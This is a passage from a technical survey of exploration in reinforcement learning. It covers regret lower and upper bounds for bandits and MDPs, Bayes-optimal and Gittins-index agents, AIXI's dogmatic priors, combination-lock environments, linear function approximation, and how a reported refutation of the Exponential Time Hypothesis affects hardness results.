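Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, confirmed the conjectured rate with a policy that a computer can run in reasonable time. Their bound replaces *D* with the span, which is the difference in long-run total reward between starting in the best state and starting in the worst. The span never exceeds the diameter and can be much smaller. For example, a state that takes a year to reach but offers nothing special increases the diameter without increasing the span. However, their guarantee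 contains another term that grows slightly more slowly than √T but has a much larger coefficient. For ten states, ten actions and a span of 20, this term is larger than the √T term until about 10⁷³ steps, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

### The bound with resets

When the environment resets after each episode, a mistake's effects end with the episode, and the episode length *H* replaces the diameter in the bound. In *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) proved that if each action has the same effect at every step of the episode, the lower bound is of order √(HSAT) over *T* total decisions. If an action's effect can differ from step to step, the agent has about *H* times as much to learn, and the bound rises to √(H²SAT).

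In the hard example, the agent chooses how long to wait in a starting state, then follows a path through a tree of states and takes a final action. Every combination of waiting time, path and final action leads to a rewarding state with probability 1/2, except one, which has a slightly higher probability. Each episode is therefore like one pull in a bandit with about *HSA* arms, one for each combination, and a reward of about *H* for success. Over *K* episodes the regret is of order *H*√(*HSAK*), which equals √(*H*²*SAT*) because *T* = *HK*.

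Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, found a policy that attains this rate, up to logarithmic factors, for any number of episodes. Earlier policies attained it only after a long burn-in, which even in the best results was about 200 million episodes for a problem with 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps per episode. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) still gives √(H²SAT) as the best possible rate.

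Learning is still slow without the burn-in. Until the number of episodes reaches about *SAH* (20,000 in this example), the lower bound is of the same order as the total available reward. Learning would be hopeless in an environment with an enormous number of states, unless what the agent learned in one state also applied to others. The logarithms in Zhang and colleagues' guarantee also matter, since they amount to a factor of about 2,300 at 20,000 episodes and 90 percent confidence.

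### Many acceptable answers

The hard bandit problem has a single best arm, but many real tasks have several good solutions. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, mention writing code, solving mathematics problems and recommending products. If *A* of the *K* arms are equally good and better than the rest (*A* now counts best arms rather than actions), they show that the worst-case regret is of order

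((K − A)/√(KA)) · √T,

apart from logarithms. For 1,000 arms and 10,000 decisions, the rate compares with the earlier guarantee of √(KT/A) as follows, with constants and logarithms left out:

| Number of best arms | Earlier guarantee | Rate of Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,162 | 3,159 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 990 |
| 100 | 316 | 285 |
| 500 | 141 | 71 |
| 990 | 101 | 1 |

The policy that attains this rate runs MOSS on a random subset of the arms and never plays the others. When 100 of 1,000 arms are tied for best, the subset has 94 arms, so the policy has far fewer to explore. The chance that the subset contains no best arm is about 1 in 34,000, so such failures add at most about 0.3 points to the expected regret over 10,000 decisions.

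Ji and colleagues used the same policy as earlier work but improved the analysis by counting the cases in which every arm the policy keeps is a best arm. When 990 of the 1,000 arms are best, the policy keeps only 11. All 11 are best with a probability of about 89 percent, and the regret is then zero. The low expected regret depends on this happening by chance. Ji and colleagues proved that any policy with such a low expected regret must have regret of order √T with a probability that does not vanish as the horizon grows.

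The policy must be given a rough estimate of the number of best arms. Suppose it is tuned for 100 best arms and keeps 94 arms, but only 4 of the 1,000 are best. There is a 67 percent chance that it has discarded all four and can never find them. Keeping every arm would avoid this failure, but Ji and colleagues proved that no policy can avoid the underlying trade-off. If a policy is nearly optimal when there are *A* best arms, then on some problem with a much smaller number of best arms, *B*, its regret is about √(A/B) times the best achievable worst-case regret. For *A* = 100 and *B* = 4, this factor is 5.

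The reason is again a lack of evidence. To have low regret when 100 arms are best, a policy must soon stop exploring the other 900. If four of those 900 are even better, it has probably pulled them too rarely to notice. Expecting too few best arms is a milder mistake. The policy keeps more arms than it needs and spends longer comparing them, but it is unlikely to discard all the best ones.

### Guarantees and typical losses

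A common objection to worst-case bounds is that real problems are rarely the hardest ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning often works far better in practice than its worst-case guarantees. In the ten-treatment example, a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.032 reduces the rough estimate of the loss by two thirds. Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric (2021), in *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs*, derived a lower bound specific to each episodic problem, as Lai and Robbins did for bandits. In some simple MDPs, this bound is considerably smaller than in the general case and does not depend on the smallest gap between actions.

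A worst-case bound limits what anyone can guarantee before knowing which problem they face. With ten treatments and 10,000 patients, no method can guarantee an expected loss below 64 recoveries for every possible set of treatments. To guarantee a smaller loss, the doctor has to know something about the treatments, for example that one is at least 10 percentage points better than the rest. Estimating the typical loss also requires an assumption about which problems are typical.

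Hard problems can easily arise in practice. In medicine, for example, one of ten treatments could be 1.4 percentage points better than the rest. The adversary also doesn't need to know the policy, because the proof by Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi averages over which arm is best. If the best treatment is chosen uniformly at random and the gap is about √(K/T), every policy still has an expected regret of order √(KT).

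Zhang and colleagues also proved bounds that shrink when the environment is less random. In a nearly deterministic environment, the square-root term almost disappears, but a term of order SAH² remains, and they showed that no policy can avoid it in general. An agent may have to try each of *A* actions in each of *S* states at each of *H* steps, and each time it can lose an episode's reward of up to *H*. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, this comes to 400,000 points, or the full reward of 20,000 episodes.

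## What a Bayes-optimal agent with a correct prior still pays

Worst-case bounds assume nothing about which problems are likely. A prior supplies that information. Suppose the prior is correct, meaning that the environment is drawn from it, and the agent has unlimited computing power. Even this agent usually has positive regret, because regret compares it with an agent that already knows the environment.

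### Two comparators

Suppose an agent has 10 rounds and two arms. The known arm gives a reward of 0.5 on every pull. The unknown arm has a 0.3 probability of being one that gives 1 on every pull, and otherwise it gives 0 on every pull, so a single pull reveals which it is.

| | Unknown arm pays 1 | Unknown arm pays 0 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never try it | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Try it once, then use the better arm | 10 | 4.5 | 6.15 |
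| Know the truth from the start | 10 | 5 | 6.5 |

The Bayes-optimal agent tries the unknown arm in the first round. Its expected reward is 6.15, the highest any policy can achieve with the same information, but still 0.35 less than the average reward of an agent that knows the truth.

Better reasoning can't remove the 0.35 loss, because the agent can only distinguish the two cases by pulling the arm. The results here have no noise. The loss comes from the 70 percent of cases in which the agent uses a round to find out that the arm is worthless. The agent should therefore give up at most 0.35 in reward to be told in advance which case it is in.

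Over *T* rounds, trying the unknown arm first earns 0.65*T* − 0.35 and never trying it earns 0.5*T*. Trying it earns less over two rounds (0.95 against 1.0) but more over three (1.6 against 1.5). Trying it is therefore better whenever the horizon is at least three rounds, and the regret is 0.35 at every such horizon.

A Bayes-optimal agent can also incur regret when it doesn't explore. With 10 rounds, trying the unknown arm is worthwhile only if the probability that it is good exceeds 1/11. If that probability is 5 percent, the agent never tries the arm, and its average regret is 0.25 because the arm is occasionally good.

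### Planning over beliefs

When results are noisy, one pull no longer settles the question, and the agent has to plan for every record of results it might see. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it can do this by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last decision. With no decisions left, the future reward is zero. For any earlier record, the value *V* is the largest, over the arms *a*, of

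ρ_a · (1 + V(record plus a success on a)) + (1 − ρ_a) · V(record plus a failure on a),

where ρ_a is the probability, given the record, that the next pull of arm *a* succeeds. If every success rate is equally plausible beforehand, an arm with *w* successes in *n* pulls has ρ_a = (w + 1)/(n + 2).

Suppose a doctor has three patients, an established treatment that cures 55 percent, and a new treatment whose cure rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The new treatment has a 50 percent chance of curing the first patient, so it looks slightly worse. If it fails, its estimated cure rate drops to 1/3, and the doctor should give the other two patients the established treatment, for 1.10 expected cures. If it succeeds, its estimated cure rate rises to 2/3. Giving it to the second patient, and then giving the third whichever treatment looks better, yields 1.35 expected cures.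 Starting with the new treatment therefore yields 0.5 × (1 + 1.35) + 0.5 × 1.10 = 1.725 expected cures, compared with 1.65 from using only the established treatment. A doctor who knew the new treatment's true cure rate from the start would average 1.95.

The calculation is simple, but the table of records grows quickly. Allied analysts struggled with the bandit problem during the Second World War. Jacko quotes the mathematician Peter Whittle, who recalled a suggestion to drop it over Germany as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage". In 1964 a programmer solved a version with 25 decisions on a scientific computer. Jacko has since computed the optimal first choice, and the value of the whole trial, for up to 4,440 patients and two treatments.

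If 3,000 patients each receive one of two treatments, with uniform priors on the success rates, a doctor who knew both rates would expect to cure 2,000. Jacko calculated that the Bayes-optimal policy would fall short of that by only about 5 cures on average. Giving everyone the same untested treatment would fall short by 500.

### The Gittins index

Each extra arm multiplies the number of records, so dynamic programming soon becomes impractical. John Gittins found a way to consider each arm separately when the agent discounts future rewards. A reward *t* rounds from now has a weight of γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. One can think of γ as the agent's chance of surviving another round.

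The Gittins index of an arm is a price per pull. Suppose the agent must pay λ each time it pulls the arm, and may stop whenever it likes. The index is the highest λ at which starting is still worthwhile. The unknown arm in the 10-round example gains the agent 10 × (1 − λ) if it is good. If it is bad, the agent loses λ once and stops. The break-even price satisfies

0.3 × 10 × (1 − λ) = 0.7 × λ,

which gives λ = 0.81. The arm pays only 0.3 on average, but with 10 rounds left the agent should prefer it to any certain payment below 0.81 per round. With three rounds left the index is 0.56, and with two it is 0.46, which is why exploring beats the known arm's 0.5 only from three rounds upwards. *The Gittins Index* (2025) sums up the method as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

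Gittins proved that always pulling the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal if the arms are independent, the horizon is infinite and discounting is geometric, as above. A problem with ten arms thus splits into ten problems with one arm each. Tor Lattimore, a bandit theorist, has called this the "miraculous case".

The result depends on the discounting. An arm that a discounting agent does not pull keeps its index, because the agent discounts later rewards in the same way from every round. With a fixed horizon, postponing an arm leaves fewer rounds in which to use what the agent learns about it, so the arm's index falls.

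*Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) gives a two-round example in which the index policy is not Bayes-optimal. Rewards are normally distributed with variance 1. The mean of arm A has a prior centred on 0 with variance 1, and the mean of arm B has a prior with variance 1/2. If arm B's prior is centred on 0.1, the indices are 0.195 for A and 0.213 for B, so the index policy starts with B. Its expected total reward is then about 0.318, whereas starting with A gives 0.335. The index policy starts with B whenever B's prior mean exceeds 0.0825, but the Bayes-optimal policy does so only above 0.1165. Arm A is more uncertain, and learning about it is useful only if the agent does so in the first round.

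The difference is usually small. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, simulated both policies on two treatments with uniform priors and found nearly the same average regret at horizons up to 70.

### Near-ties and the second logarithm

Lai proved in 1987 that when the prior is spread smoothly over the arms' possible means, the average regret of every policy eventually grows at least like a constant times log² *T*, the square of the logarithm. The constant depends on the prior. Kaufmann gives a slightly more general version, in which the constant is

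C = ½ Σ_a E[h_a(θ*_−a)].

Here h_a is the prior density of arm *a*'s parameter, and θ*_−a is the largest parameter among the other arms. For a success rate μ, the parameter is log(μ/(1 − μ)). The constant therefore measures how much prior probability lies near exact ties for first place. For two treatments with uniform priors, it is 1/6.

This is consistent with good policies having regret of order log *T* on a fixed problem, because the factor in front of log *T* is proportional to 1 over the gap, and the average of that factor under a smooth prior is infinite.

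We can find the true growth rate by considering a gap *u*. A good policy such as MOSS has regret of roughly log(*Tu*²)/*u*, up to a constant, provided that *u* is well above 1/√*T*, the hardest gap for horizon *T*.

A gap between 0.01 and 0.02 is about ten times less likely under a smooth prior than a gap between 0.1 and 0.2, but it causes about ten times as much regret, apart from a logarithmic factor. The two ranges therefore contribute similar amounts to the average regret. The same holds for every doubling of the gap from 1/√*T* up to 1. There are about ten such doublings for a million decisions, and their number grows in proportion to log *T*. Each doubling's contribution also contains a logarithmic factor, so the total grows as log² *T*. The corresponding integral of log(*Tu*²)/*u* over gaps *u* from 1/√*T* to 1 is ¼ log² *T*.

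Kaufmann's proof relies on the fact that a policy whose average regret is at most of order log² *T* can't often neglect an arm that is slightly better than the others. As in the Lai–Robbins proof, the policy must then also test arms that are slightly worse. Averaging the Lai–Robbins bound wouldn't be enough, because that bound applies only to policies with low regret on every problem, and a Bayes-optimal policy needs low regret only on average.

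Like the Lai–Robbins theorem, this one describes very long horizons. For two treatments with uniform priors, log² *T*/6 is about 32 at a million patients. At 3,000 patients it is about 10.7, roughly twice the loss that Jacko computed for the optimal policy.

Even so, log² *T* is far below the worst-case rate of √*T*, because a fixed, smooth prior puts little probability on gaps near the size that makes regret largest.

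Until recently, most finite-horizon regret guarantees for Bayesian policies were of order √*T*. Atsidakou, Kveton and colleagues proved the first guarantee of order log² *T* in *Finite-Time Logarithmic Bayes Regret Upper Bounds* (2023), for a policy that pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound under its posterior. They bounded the regret for each gap and then averaged over the prior, much as in the argument above.

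Their bounds also show that regret depends on more than how uncertain the agent is. Suppose two arms have bell-curve rewards with variance 1, and each arm's mean has a bell-curve prior with standard deviation 1. If the priors have the same centre, Kaufmann's formula gives a constant of 0.28. Moving the centres three units apart reduces it to 0.03, because the agent then has a good idea which arm is better. Keeping the same centre but widening both priors to a standard deviation of 10 also gives 0.03. The agent now knows less about each arm, but near-ties are rare and a few pulls usually reveal the better one, although each of those pulls can add more regret.

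### Settling on the wrong arm for ever

A Bayes-optimal agent that discounts the future may never find the best arm. Economists call this incomplete learning. Michael Rothschild showed it in 1974 for a shop choosing between two prices, and Banks and Sundaram (1992) and Brezzi and Lai (2000) extended his result.

When one arm is known, pulling it teaches the agent nothing, so the agent's beliefs and best choice stay the same. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) states the general rule that, under the usual kinds of discounting, once the known arm becomes optimal it remains optimal at every later stage. A short run of bad luck can therefore permanently end the agent's learning.

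Suppose the known arm pays 0.5 and a new arm succeeds either 80 or 20 percent of the time, with equal prior probability. Each success multiplies the odds that the new arm is good by four, and each failure divides them by four. Solving the agent's stopping problem gives these results:

| Discount factor | Excess of failures over successes at which the agent gives up | Chance of abandoning a good arm |
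|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 6.3% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1.6% |
| 0.999 | 5 | 0.1% |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent abandons the new arm once it has two more failures than successes. The probability that the arm is good is then 1/17. One more trial would probably lose the agent 0.3, and the possible gains lie too far in the future to justify it. Abandoning the arm is rational by the agent's own standard, but if the arm is good, the agent loses 0.3 in every later round. Its undiscounted regret, averaged over the prior, grows linearly at almost 0.01 per round.

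As the discount factor approaches 1, the chance of abandoning a good arm in this example falls to zero. Frank Kelly studied the same limit in 1981 for the Gittins policy with several unknown arms. Jacko explains that, under a condition on the prior, the policy reduces to pulling the arm with the fewest failures so far and breaking ties in favour of the arm with the most successes. Any arm with a success rate below 1 keeps failing, so the agent keeps returning to every arm and eventually learns which is best.

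Kelly's limiting policy gathers enough data to identify the better arm but keeps pulling the worse one. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, a failure comes every 2.5 pulls on average for the better arm and every 2 pulls for the worse one. Keeping the failures equal therefore gives the worse arm four ninths of the pulls, the same share as under Robbins's policy of switching after each failure. For a discount factor just below 1, Kelly described an agent that first keeps the failures nearly equal, then gradually moves away from that pattern, and finally pulls one arm for ever.

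An agent that maximises its undiscounted total reward over a fixed horizon does better. For two arms with Gaussian rewards and priors, Lattimore proved that the Bayes-optimal policy's regret on any fixed problem grows at most logarithmically with the horizon. This holds even if the prior is badly wrong, though the agent may then take a long time to recover. The policy depends on the horizon, and a longer horizon makes it worth testing an unpromising arm more often.

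### AIXI and the dogmatic prior

Incomplete learning also occurs in environments far more general than bandits. In 2000 Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI, an uncomputable agent that is Bayes-optimal under a prior giving some probability to every computable environment. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of what it does, but not necessarily of actions it never takes.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unlucky choice of prior can stop AIXI from exploring. They start with an ordinary universal prior and any computable policy, such as "always pull the left arm". They then add an environment that behaves as the prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They call the result a dogmatic prior.

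Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the added environment has ten times the weight of the ordinary prior. The agent then believes there is a 10/11 probability that deviating would be disastrous. Following the policy can't change this belief, because both hypotheses predict the same results. The expected reward from deviating is at most 1/11, or about 0.09, per round. The agent therefore keeps pulling the left arm as long as it expects an average reward above 0.1 from it, even if deviating is actually safe and the right arm would always give a reward of 1.

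If the dogmatic prior is correct, the agent behaves sensibly, since 10 out of 11 deviations would be disastrous. It does badly only in worlds with low prior probability. An agent that only predicts a sequence would discover that its prior was mistaken, because it receives the same data whatever it believes, but AIXI's beliefs determine which data it collects, so its bias can last indefinitely.

A less contrived prior doesn't entirely solve the problem. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes a result by Laurent Orseau known as the "good enough effect". In one environment, a familiar action pays 1/2 each time, while exploring leads through a long series of states that pay nothing. A discounting Bayes-optimal agent eventually stops exploring there. Another computable environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards exploration leads to a reward of 1 in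 every round. The agent never discovers this and keeps collecting 1/2. Orseau's theorem applies to every prior that gives positive probability to all computable environments.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can reduce these failures. But AIXI maximises expected discounted reward under its own prior, so extra exploration can never raise that expected reward and will usually lower it.

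## Environments where reward depends on a long exact sequence of actions

A combination lock is the standard example of a deterministic environment that is hard to explore. Each episode has *H* steps, one action is right at each step, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the end only if it chose the right action every time. With two actions and 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences.

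### What a failed attempt reveals

Suppose the agent learns only at the end of each episode whether the lock has opened. Each failure rules out only one sequence. If every sequence is initially equally likely to be correct, the agent needs about 524,000 episodes on average, whatever order it tries them in. With only 1,000 episodes, it has less than a 0.1 percent chance of opening the lock.

Now suppose a warning light comes on at the first wrong step. With only two actions to choose from, the agent can infer that the other one was right. It learns the correct action for one step from each failed episode, so it fails at most 20 times.

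A lock could also check the sequence at intervals. If it checks every five steps, the agent has to solve four short locks with 32 sequences each, one after another.

| Lock checks the sequence | Most failures possible | Average failures |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 1,048,575 | 524,287.5 |
| Every 10 steps | 2,046 | 1,023 |
| Every 5 steps | 124 | 62 |
| Every 2 steps | 30 | 15 |
| Every step | 20 | 10 |

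Every row has the same reward and the same number of sequences. One extra check halfway through cuts the average number of failures by a factor of about 500. The number of failures on a long task thus depends much less on the task's length than on what the agent can observe along the way. It also depends on the agent's prior knowledge, since pretraining may already make the right sequence likely.

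### Random and directed exploration

Many reinforcement learning programs explore by "dithering", which means usually taking the action with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one. The warning light doesn't help them open the lock, because every estimate stays at zero until the first reward arrives. If the agent breaks ties at random, it chooses every action by a coin flip and needs about a million episodes on average to open the lock.

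*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) contrasts these environments with bandits, where occasional random choices give regret of order *T*^(2/3), which is worse than √*T* but still useful. On a combination lock, the same method needs on the order of 2^*H* episodes. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion for a chain of states along which the agent can move left or right.

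Dithering, or occasionally choosing actions at random, reduces reward even after the agent has found the sequence. If there are two actions at each step and the agent picks randomly 10 percent of the time, it errs on 5 percent of steps and completes a 20-step sequence in only 36 percent of episodes.

Directed exploration instead steers the agent towards actions whose results it doesn't know. One method is optimism, the principle behind UCB, which here means giving every untried action the highest value it could have. When the warning light shows that an action was wrong, the agent lowers its estimate for that action. In the next episode it repeats the steps it has already settled and tries something new at the first unsettled one. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) shows that an optimistic agent learns a chain of *N* states within *N* episodes. The paper's term for this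 is "deep exploration", because the agent takes several steps from which it learns nothing to reach a place where it can learn.

Small rewards along the way can make these environments harder. In a lock described in *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the first wrong step gives a reward of 0.1 half the time, while opening the lock gives 1. An agent that follows the rewards it has seen so far will learn to take wrong steps. *ReversedQ* (2026) uses an environment with two locks, one with a reward of 0.25 and the other with a reward of 1. An agent that opens the lock with the smaller reward and stops exploring loses 0.75 in every later episode.

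*Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) tested Neural-E³ on a noisy lock, where each action's effect was reversed with probability 0.1. Neural-E³ directs its exploration by planning with a learned model of the environment. On the version without misleading rewards, it reached the optimal reward in most of its five runs at every lock length tested. It earned less than three standard methods while exploring, but more afterwards.

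### Values that are linear in known features

When there are too many states to visit, an agent has to generalise, usually by estimating the value of an action from features of the situation. For a doctor, these might include the patient's age, test results and current drugs.

Let Q*(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on. The environment is linearly realisable if

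Q*(s, a) = φ₁(s, a)·θ₁ + … + φ_d(s, a)·θ_d

for every state and action. The agent knows the *d* features φ but not the weights θ. This looks like a very helpful assumption, because the agent has only *d* numbers to learn, however many states there are. If it could observe noisy values of Q* directly, ordinary linear regression would find the weights from a number of samples polynomial in *d*. But to observe Q* after an action, the agent must act optimally for the rest of the episode, and it doesn't yet know how.

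This is not an obstacle when both transitions and rewards are deterministic. Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 2013 that an agent then needs to act suboptimally at most *d* times, because each mistake gives it an equation that removes one unknown. The silent lock is also deterministic, but fitting all of its million possible settings would take about a million features.

Random rewards change the result. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) considers a planner that can query a simulator for any action in any state. The planner knows all the states, actions and features, Q* is exactly linear in the features, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. To guarantee a policy within 9/128 (about 0.07) of the optimum, the planner still needs at least min(e^Ω(*d*), Ω(2^*H*)) queries in the worst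 case, where *d* is the number of features and *H* is the number of steps.

The proof uses the fact that in *d* dimensions, at most *d* directions can all be perpendicular to each other, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with *d*. Weisz and colleagues give each action one of these nearly perpendicular directions and secretly choose one action as the best. The hidden weights point in that action's direction, so the formula gives it a high value and all the others low, nearly equal values.

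The planner can find the best action by trying it, but there are exponentially many candidates. Other actions give no reward until the last step, when they give a random reward that depends slightly on the hidden weights. This signal is so weak that measuring it takes a number of queries exponential in *H*. The planner also can't postpone the decision, because the reward from the best action shrinks by a roughly constant factor at every step. Choosing any other action at the first step loses at least 1/4.

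The huge number of actions does not by itself explain this result, because linear regression can handle any number of possible inputs and a later lower bound needs far fewer actions. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) proved that with *d* features and *H* steps, min(*d*^(1/4), *H*^(1/2)) actions are enough to force an exponential number of queries, though the exponent also shrinks to that order. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, this means ten actions.

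If the number of actions *A* is fixed and transitions are deterministic, the planner needs a number of queries polynomial in (*dH*/δ)^*A*, where δ is the allowed loss. For *d* = 100 features, *H* = 100 steps and δ = 0.1, that expression is 10¹⁰ with two actions and 10²⁵ with five.

### Learning without a simulator

In the 2020 construction, the best action's advantage is exponentially small near the end of the episode. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, asked whether learning becomes easy if the best action is clearly better in every state. They kept exact linear realisability and an exponential number of actions, and added a gap of at least 1/24 between the best action and any worse one. Their learner has no simulator, so it can only play episodes from the start, and transitions may be random.

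They proved that such a learner needs at least 2^(*c* · min(*d*, *H*)) samples, for some constant *c* > 0, to have more than a 10 percent chance of finding a policy within 0.05 of the optimum. In their example, each ordinary action ends the episode with probability at least 1/2 and otherwise leads to another state. The learner can find out which action is best only by taking it or by surviving to the last step. With 20 steps, its chance of getting there through ordinary actions is at most 1 in 524,288 per episode.

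The constants make the bound weak when the number of features, *d*, is modest. The construction has about e^(*d*/288) actions, which is over a million for *d* = 4,000 but only 32 for *d* = 1,000.

A learner with a simulator could solve the same example easily, because it could query the last step directly. Each reward there is a weighted sum of known features, so about *d* well-chosen queries give enough equations to find the hidden weights. More generally, such a learner can work backwards from the last step. The gap ensures that small errors in its estimates don't change which action looks best, so the learner can follow the right policy for the later steps and use the results to learn the step before them. This takes a polynomial number of queries.

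Wang and colleagues point out that in small MDPs the best known bounds are nearly the same with and without a simulator. With linear features, being able to start from any state can reduce the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial. Choosing the starting state is possible with a simulated robot, which a programmer can restore to any saved state, but not with a medical patient.

### Assumptions that make learning polynomial

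The number of samples needed for learning becomes polynomial if the features describe how the environment changes as well as the optimal values. In a linear MDP, both the expected reward and the probability of moving to each next state are linear in the features. A doctor's features would then have to predict the patient's next condition, not just the eventual chance of recovery.

This helps because the agent can learn backwards even from imperfect estimates. If the values it assigns to next week's states are linear, the corresponding values for this week are also linear, so regression can find them. This property is called linear Bellman completeness. *Computationally Efficient RL under Linear Bellman Completeness for Deterministic Dynamics* (2024) notes that the property also covers the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard model in control engineering.

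Another condition is low Bellman rank, which Nan Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2017. It limits the rank of a table that has a row for each way of reaching a given step and a column for each candidate value function. Each entry is the candidate's average error, which is the average difference between its value at that step and the next reward plus its value at the next state. If the table has rank *M*, some set of *M* rows determines all the others, so a candidate with zero average error in those *M* rows has zero average error in every row.

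It is hard to know whether a real task meets such conditions. Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026) explain in *Frozen Policy Iteration* that adding features can destroy Bellman completeness, because each new feature creates new value functions whose Bellman backups must also be linear. This is a problem for neural networks with billions of parameters, whose features nobody can pick by hand.

They therefore assume that the values of every policy, not just the best one, are linear in the features. Adding features cannot break this assumption. They also require deterministic transitions, which they consider realistic for several standard benchmarks, including simulated robots and Atari games with a certain source of randomness switched off. Their policy's regret over *T* episodes is of order √(*d*²*H*⁶*T*), up to logarithmic factors. With ten features and 20 steps, even this polynomial bound exceeds the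 total available reward until about 16 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

If the optimal values of both states and actions are linear in the features everywhere, and the agent knows all the features in advance, a polynomial number of samples is enough. Weisz, Szepesvári and György show that the exponential bound applies again if the values are linear only over the states the agent can reach. This matters for robots because their reachable states often form a complicated shape, which features that fit everywhere would have to encode.

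The exponential bounds are worst-case, so real tasks may be much easier. But a good set of features for the optimal values does not by itself guarantee that an agent can learn quickly.

### When data suffice but computation does not

The bounds above are statistical, so they hold even for an agent with unlimited computing power. A computational bound limits how quickly any program can find a good policy, even when a modest number of samples contains enough information to identify one.

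Suppose someone engraves a logic puzzle on the silent lock, and the puzzle's only solution is the correct sequence. An agent with unlimited computing power could solve the puzzle and open the lock on its first attempt. If the sequence is long, solving the puzzle might take a real computer at least as long as trying sequences on the lock.

Researchers have built such environments from 3-SAT, a puzzle with true-or-false variables and a list of conditions. Each condition requires at least one of three statements to hold, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and the task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold together. In 2022 Kane, Liu, Lovett and Mahajan used 3-SAT to study environments with two actions, deterministic transitions, random rewards and linear optimal values. A polynomial number of samples is enough to learn in these environments, but they proved that no polynomial-time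 algorithm can do so unless NP = RP. That equality would mean randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, strengthened an earlier lower bound on computation time to an exponential one for problems with three actions. In their construction, each state contains a proposed solution to a 3-SAT problem, and the agent's actions change the values of its variables. Only an agent that finds a correct solution quickly can expect a large reward. Other attempts are rewarded so rarely that the agent would need exponentially many episodes to learn anything from the rewards. An algorithm that learned quickly in this environment could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

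Both exponential bounds in the 2023 paper assume the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every randomised algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(*cn*) for some constant *c* > 0. OpenAI refuted the ordinary version in October 2026. Its algorithm takes time 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*), apart from a polynomial factor, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. Both algorithms are deterministic, and a deterministic algorithm is a randomised one that makes no random choices, so the randomised hypothesis is false too.

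Karimi and Tan (2025) used the same hypothesis to prove part of a result in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*. They assume that values are linear for every policy in a given set, and ask how hard it is to match the best policy in that set. A greedy policy always takes the action with the highest score, while a softmax policy chooses at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely.

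| Lower bound | What it assumes about computation | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentially many simulator queries (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári) | Nothing | Stands |
| Exponentially many samples without a simulator (Wang and colleagues) | Nothing | Stands |
| No polynomial-time learning with two actions (2022) | NP ≠ RP | Stands |
| Exponential time with three actions (Kane and colleagues) | Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | Loses its support |
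| No polynomial-time learning for greedy policies (Karimi and Tan) | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Exponential time for softmax policies (Karimi and Tan) | Randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis | Loses its support |

The bounds that lost their support may still be true, a point Fortnow makes about the hypothesis's consequences in general. The new algorithms also don't provide a faster way to learn, because the proofs turn a fast learner into a fast 3-SAT solver, not the other way round.

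A weaker assumption might preserve much of the result. Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, suggests in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) assuming that, for some *c* between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(*n*^*c*). If this also holds for randomised algorithms, the construction by Kane and colleagues should still rule out learning in time below roughly exp(*d*^(*c*/4)) when *H* is about as large as *d*. This bound grows faster than any polynomial, though more slowly than their original bound of about exp(*d*^(1/4)).

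The refutation has little immediate effect on actual computing times. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store.

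## Environments that keep changing

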